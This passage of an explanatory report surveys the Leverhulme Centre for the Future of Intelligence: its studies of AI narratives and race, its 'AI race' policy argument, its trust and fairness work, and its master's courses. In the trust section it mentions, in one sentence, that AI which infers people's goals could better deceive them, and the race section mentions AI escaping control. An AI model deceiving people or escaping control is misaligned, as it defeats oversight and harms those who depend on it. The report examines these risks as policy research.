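The 300 works behind the scheme, and almost everything else the first project discussed, came from the English-speaking West. Nobody could tell from them whether the fear of a servant that rebels is universal or local. CFI therefore began a second project, Global AI Narratives, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Cave later co-edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a book about how different cultures picture intelligent machines.

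Japan was the project's opening example. According to the Royal Society report, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool than a servant or slave. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot that does nothing without its remote control, so rebellion is hardly an issue. British newspapers illustrate stories about AI with the Terminator, and the nearest Japanese equivalent is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat.

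In the Middle Ages, Western Europe lost the craft of building automata for roughly a thousand years, while the Byzantine and Islamic worlds kept it. Around 850 the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, described a water-powered organ in their *Book of Ingenious Devices*. Cave and Dihal think that Latin Christians came to view such machines with awe and suspicion partly because they associated them with a foreign and infidel East. If so, their attitudes depended on who owned the technology as well as on what it did, as does much of today's worry about AI companies.

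Writers can easily mistake the content of a country's stories for evidence of what its people believe. *Scary Robots* says that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Its source is the Royal Society report, which describes Japanese characters, such as a popular robot cat, rather than Japanese opinion, and does not discuss South Korea. The claim may well be true, but the report is not evidence for it.

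### Who builds AI in films

*Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, examines who creates AI in films. The team started from 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films. Of these, 142, dating from 1920 to 2020, featured AI, and 86 of those showed or mentioned its creators. The team counted 116 AI scientists and engineers, of whom nine (8%) were female.

The 116 include ten corporations and several robots and aliens. Counting only the humans makes little difference, as 7 of the 95 are women. Cave and colleagues' comparison with real life, where women make up 22% of AI professionals, is more doubtful because it sets a century of cinema against a recent workforce. The first woman in their count appears in 1997, in an Austin Powers film, and six of the nine appear from 2013 onwards. The share in recent films, which is the right figure to compare with 22%, must therefore be higher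 than 8%.

The films also portray these characters differently by gender. The team classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses: 37 male characters, about a third of the men, and one of the nine women. In *Transcendence*, the husband and wife are both AI researchers with doctorates, but a fan asks only the husband for an autograph, and the wife goes on stage to introduce his lecture. None of the 142 films had a woman as its sole director.

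### The Whiteness of AI

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that the English-speaking West imagines intelligent machines as White, and that this is not accidental. They capitalise "White" when they mean ethnicity and use lower case for the colour.

The argument depends on people seeing machines as having a race. The best evidence is an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who tinted pictures of a humanoid robot to match the skin of Black and White people. When asked the robot's race, 53% to 70% of participants chose the one that matched the tint, and only 7% to 20% said the question did not apply. In later tests with a shooting game, players showed much the same racial bias towards tinted robots as towards people.

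Cave and Dihal's next premise is that most of these machines are White. They cite the Terminator, RoboCop, the android "replicants" of *Blade Runner* and the voice of HAL in *2001*. They also repeat a story that an employee who asked about supporting African American English in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was told that Apple's products were for "the premium market". To examine stock pictures, they ran two Google image searches in April 2020. A search for "artificial intelligence" returned only four relevant pictures, two with White human hands and two with white robots. Adding "robot" brought up many more white machines. However, a robot made of white plastic is not obviously White, and Bartneck's experiment does not settle this, because it used skin tones.

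White designers may make machines that look like themselves, but Cave and Dihal say this cannot be the whole explanation, since the same industry has often made its aliens non-White. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature, and critics saw a West Indian one in Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars*. This is the weakest step in the argument. Superman is an alien too, and a handful of examples can't show whether aliens are less White than androids, though a count like the one in the film study could.

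Their own explanation is that Western culture has long treated intelligence, professional standing and power as White qualities, partly to justify colonial rule. When it imagines a machine with those qualities, it imagines a White one. They add a more speculative idea, that White machine servants let White people dream of a life of ease with no people of colour in it, even as staff. They expect three harms:

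- The pictures strengthen the prejudice they came from, and may influence who enters the field.
- They place machines above people of colour in a social hierarchy, which could matter when software makes decisions about those people.
- They direct concern towards white-collar professionals, when marginalised groups are likely to suffer more.

Cave and Dihal present all of this as interpretation that needs further investigation.

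Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not racism or colonialism. This largely fails to address the paper it criticises, which is about films, pictures and voices. The paper's claims could hold even if the mathematics is neutral.

The philosopher Shelley Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agreed with much of the paper but found it too simple. She pointed out that designers often do not copy themselves. Men have built many of the robots and assistants on sale, yet these tend to be feminine, with soft voices and endless patience. In the stock pictures, by contrast, 14 of the 18 top results in Cave and Dihal's second search show brooding male robots. Park also noted that White machines in films are not always clever or powerful. Some are innocent children, and others are failing old models that people throw away.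 She did not think different casting would solve the problem. Darth Vader has the voice of a Black actor, James Earl Jones, which gives the villain a Black voice without changing the story.

In their reply, *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal accepted that White machines vary, but said that only White machines are allowed to. A White android can be a genius, a thug or a child, while the others get a few stereotyped parts. Their example is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which the White android Ava is eloquent and escapes, the East Asian Kyoko is a silent servant, and the Black Jasmine has no head. The film's casting is less clear-cut than this suggests, since a Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, plays the genius who built them all. But the reply improves the argument. The 2020 paper came close to saying that people always imagine intelligent machines as White, and any counterexample damages that claim.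 A claim about the range of parts allows for exceptions, and someone could check it by counting.

The reply also takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Making robots White repeats the old pattern, but making robot servants Black or Asian repeats the worse one of casting Black and Asian people as servants. Sparrow would avoid human-looking machines where possible. Cave and Dihal hesitate to go that far, because one study found that people, and Black participants especially, felt closer to a chatbot of their own race. They prefer stories that give powerful roles to non-White machines or that attack the stereotype, such as *Westworld*, where the android Maeve leads a revolt.

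### Do the stories change anything?

Most of this research describes either what is in the stories or what people think about AI. To show that stories shape expectations, researchers would need to link the two, and there is little evidence of such a link.

*Scary Robots* offers mixed evidence on whether stories shape what people expect of AI. Women were less likely than men to have heard of the uprising scenario (39% against 48%), and the researchers suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. But people with lower incomes and less education were also less likely to have heard of it (39% against 47%), although tabloid newspapers illustrate even fairly harmless AI news with the Terminator. This surprised the researchers, and it casts some doubt on the idea that such pictures teach people what to fear. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing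 AI, though nobody had asked them where their ideas came from.

The film study does not measure influence either. The peer-reviewed version, also called *Who makes AI?*, treats it as well established that media portrayals affect careers. One of its sources is a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully of *The X-Files* a role model. The survey was co-published by 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the programme, and it can't show how many of these women would have become scientists anyway.

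The evidence about developers is mostly anecdotal. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study by Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard based on interviews with 20 researchers in Britain, identified six areas in which literature plays a part, including choice of career, choice of research topic and thinking about ethics. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a US Navy report that referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Cave has said in a University of Cambridge article that Elon Musk modelled his public image on Iron Man. These cases make it plausible that stories matter to some people who build or buy AI, but they don't show that anyone built something different as a result.

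Experience may now matter more than fiction in shaping expectations of AI. The UK government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that pessimism about AI's effect on society grew after late 2022, as more people used chatbots and felt they understood the technology. If far-fetched stories were the main source of fear, familiarity should have reduced it. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a more recent survey by King's College London, in which two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and jobs were a prominent worry. Obsolescence, which people can imagine without the help of films, also caused the most concern in *Scary Robots*.

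The most direct test would be an experiment in which researchers show people a randomly chosen film or news story, then ask months later what they fear and which policies they support. To find out whether a story affected regulation, someone would have to trace particular clauses back through drafts and hearings. The Royal Society report called for a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers, and for studies comparing media coverage with public opinion and policy in several countries. Those comparisons would be especially useful if researchers followed the countries over time, because stories and attitudes in one place may simply share a cause.

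## Research on AI risk, policy and ethics, and the master's courses

CFI's research on risk and policy grew out of three early projects, on autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, and trust and transparency. Because military demand is a strong incentive to build very capable AI, CFI wanted the weapons project to connect people concerned with military AI to experts in international law and the history of arms control. The innovation project examined how companies could balance commercial duties against long-term challenges. CFI noted that other industries had tried to build a culture of responsibility, with mixed results.

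CFI now lists both as completed projects. Responsible innovation continues as a theme of a larger programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR). The weapons project has no obvious successor, though AI:FAR has studied AI in defence. The trust project grew into a programme called AI: Trust and Society.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

AI:FAR studies how the long-term development of AI can be, in CFI's words, "demonstrably safe and maximally beneficial to humanity". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it. It is a joint programme with CSER, so only part of its work can be credited to CFI.

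The programme's sense of urgency has changed. An undated CFI page describes many of AI's most transformative effects as decades away, and justifies early work on the grounds that safety norms adopted now will help with later systems. In AI:FAR's *Research themes*, the team describes itself as "now heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI and the organisations developing it.

One of its methods is a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, about how governments and companies might behave as AI transforms the world. The organisers have run the game with decision-makers in industry and policy, and AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* lists a 2024 paper on what such games suggest about AI races. A game can help officials think through a crisis before they face one, but it is poor evidence of what real governments would do because the designers choose the rules.

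### Is it dangerous to call AI a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-known argument about races is older than the game. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that the language of a race is itself a risk. The paper jointly won the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Cave was then running CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER, so the two centres share the credit. The argument goes roughly as follows:

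1. People increasingly describe AI as a race for strategic advantage, and not only in military contexts.
2. They are partly right, since companies compete for a few talented researchers and China has announced that it wants to lead the world.
3. A real race would tempt competitors to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely.
4. Talk of a race can bring about the same dangers.
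5. Researchers should therefore look for ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and a simple example shows when that step holds. Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the careful country gets 0. A country that puts the chance of its rival rushing at p expects 3(1 − p) from being careful and 2(1 − p) + p from rushing, so being careful is better as long as p is below one half. A government that puts the chance at 30% will be careful. If it comes to believe from speeches and newspapers that the chance is 60%, it will rush, and its rival will then have good reason to rush too.

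If the reward for rushing alone rises from 2 to 4, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and a change of language will help only if it also changes how much people think there is to win. The argument is therefore strong if rushing alone is worth clearly less than developing AI safely together, and much weaker if it is worth more, as it would be if the winner took everything.

In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined who has promoted the idea of an AI race with China. One of them summarised the work for the AI news site Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people at most mental work. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024,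 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only cautiously, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise the computing power that a state project to build AGI would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

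"Fiction" may be slightly too strong. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said that they want to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more careful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This weaker claim is enough to support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, which is most useful while a race can still be avoided.

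Some people who fear catastrophe draw the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, the reward for rushing ahead alone is enormous, and a democracy that holds back may hand that reward to someone else. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany had built it first, though it is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War.

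Rendall and colleagues reply that a race could also end in defeat, in war, or in AI that nobody controls. The last possibility is the strongest reply to Aschenbrenner, because a country that loses control of its own superintelligence gains nothing by coming first. The value of winning therefore depends on how likely the winner is to keep control, and people who disagree about racing often disagree about that likelihood.

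Another objection is that slowing down is also dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether the greatest risk comes from a rapid race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals may misjudge each other's strength. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, slowing down would prolong it.

Most of the present harms of AI have nothing to do with a race between countries. A biased hiring program turns down good applicants whether or not China is building one too. But talk of an AI race can still block a remedy. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

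In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy, also at Cambridge, published essays by politicians, researchers and others similarly arguing against describing AI development as a race. The argument now has support well beyond the two centres where it began, but the wording of US policy has moved towards the race framing. The first line of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the country as in a race for global dominance.

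### Should work on present and future harms be joined?

The founders meant CFI to study both near-term and long-term issues. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the combination in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a short comment in Nature Machine Intelligence. They observed that one community of researchers works on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, while another works on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Many people see the two as unconnected.

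Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people who worry about AI's long-term effects should also care about the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens later. They also argued that people working on short-term problems could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. The first argument is stronger, because a regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software will be better prepared to inspect more dangerous systems, but a lawyer fighting a biased welfare algorithm has little use for a forecast about superintelligence.

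Baum (2018) had already proposed a truce between "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. In an earlier article, Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Crawford's complaint is about limited attention. Showing that two subjects are connected does not answer it, because connected subjects can still compete for money and parliamentary time. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives the example of governments setting up taskforces on the most advanced AI while protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance still rest on inadequate laws. The objection is serious, but the example shows only that governments acted on advanced AI and neglected these other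 problems. It would be stronger with evidence that they would have updated those laws if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

The objection from the other side concerns how much is at stake. Coefficient Giving is a large American funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* explains that it supports work on AI safety and governance because many experts think that misuse, loss of control or drastic social change could endanger civilisation. Someone who accepts this can grant that rules on hiring software build useful habits and still think that a year spent directly on controlling powerful AI does far more good. The objection is stronger because habits and institutions take years to mature, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

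But if AGI is that close, the two communities are increasingly worried about the same companies and the same models, and "near-term" and "long-term" become poor names for what divides them. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* also argued that people use the labels inconsistently. American companies have cited Chinese competition to oppose both limits on facial recognition and safety tests for powerful models, so the two groups face the same opposing argument. Facing the same argument may be a better reason to cooperate than either of the reasons in the 2019 paper.

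People can cooperate without agreeing about which harms matter most. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy for different reasons. For example, one person might support mandatory testing of new models because it would catch discrimination, and another because it would catch help with weapons. This requires less of each side than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal and seems more practical.

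### AI: Trust and Society

CFI's other programme in this area concerns how AI already in use affects society, and how people can use it while preserving fairness, accountability and democracy. Its director is Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine learning researcher who has led the trust and transparency project since the launch in 2016.

The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* describes three strands of that project. Work on transparency looked for ways to explain the decisions of neural networks, which learn without producing a chain of reasoning that a person can easily follow. Work on reliability dealt with systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in. One idea was for a system to monitor its surroundings and, if they changed too much, alert someone and switch to a safer mode. Work on trustworthiness considered AI that infers people's beliefs and goals. Such a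 system might work better with people, but it would also be better at deceiving them.

*Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (2021), which Weller wrote with five others, is an example of the programme's technical work on fairness. It concerns decisions where gathering more information costs money. If a bank runs the same checks on every loan applicant, it will probably make more mistakes about people with short credit histories. The remedy is to keep gathering information about each applicant until the decision reaches a set threshold of confidence, so that the bank spends its budget on the cases where it is least sure. With a threshold of 90% and accurate estimates of confidence, at most about one decision in ten should be wrong, both for applicants with short credit histories and for those with long ones.

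This is a sensible way to distribute mistakes, but people with sparse records must reveal more about themselves. Extra checks also will not help if the records reflect past discrimination.

Weller's work also overlaps with AI:FAR's. He and 18 co-authors wrote a 2024 paper on computing power and the governance of AI.

### From research to policy

CFI's clearest influence on policy was on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the UK government set up to advise it on AI and data. According to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, CFI's research led to AI governance being included in the centre's remit.

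The university has an interest in making claims like this, but it also quotes Cora Govett, a deputy director in the government department responsible. She said that Cave gave her team "critical help" in establishing the need for the body, helped it identify the ethical challenges, and "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Govett was well placed to know, so Cave's influence on the early work seems real. Her statement is weaker evidence that the body would have ignored AI governance without him. Weller also sat on the body's board. This contribution belongs to CFI rather than CSER.

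The university says that CFI's researchers contributed to a parliamentary select committee's report on AI and to American and European strategies, but it does not identify what they added. It also says that the United Nations asked CFI members to lead one of four tracks at its AI for Good Summit, where they concentrated on trust in AI.

There seems to be no similarly documented case from 2025 or 2026, though some of the centre's teachers work with policymakers. The University of Cambridge's *Residentials in Cambridge*, which covers the 2025 intake of the part-time master's, mentions a pilot project with UNESCO on giving civil society a larger role in governing AI. Another teacher, Inga Ulnicane, has written commissioned reports for the European Parliament and the European Commission. Such work may well influence later rules, but nobody has yet linked it to a specific one.

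### The master's courses

CFI also tries to influence AI by teaching people who already make decisions about it. Its part-time master's, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, took its first students in October 2021. Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* quotes Cave as saying that many of AI's risks are "much more immediate than a robot revolt".

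The course lasts two years, with four week-long stays in Cambridge and online classes in between, so students can keep their jobs. Many applicants come from technology companies, and others from finance, health, education and the public sector. In 2023 Dorian Peters told the University of Cambridge that the students also included lawyers, artists, journalists and people from big city councils.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, the next intake, in September 2027, will have about 65 places, and the course receives about four applications per place. The first year covers the history and nature of AI, its ethical and social challenges, and its governance. The second covers research methods, from philosophical ethics to forecasting, and ends with a 15,000-word dissertation worth half the final grade. The syllabus includes much of CFI's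 research, such as its comparisons of human, animal and artificial intelligence and its work on the relationship between near-term and long-term challenges.

The MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, which began in 2023, is a nine-month, full-time course for people who want to do research. Students take one core module and at least four electives, but their marks come mainly from written work on subjects they choose. The centre's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* describes essays of 4,000 and 8,000 words and a dissertation of up to 12,000. Students also debate and take part in simulated negotiations, skills the centre says they "can't pick up alone at home with a chatbot".

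CFI's *Course Content* describes an earlier version of the course, whose electives included gender, colonialism, the evaluation of AI systems, robot rights and three weeks of playing Intelligence Rising. The current course still covers inequality and critical theory, but its sample questions now include whether AI could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and what people would owe to digital minds. The course includes subjects from both communities that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to bring together, though students can easily choose electives from only one.

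CFI does not appear to publish the number of MPhil students. It quotes a few graduates, including one who took a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and another who decided to pursue a PhD. The centre chose these graduates for its publicity, so their paths are weak evidence of what most graduates do. Those who want to stay can now apply for the centre's own PhD in AI and Society, which it only hoped to offer when the MPhil began.
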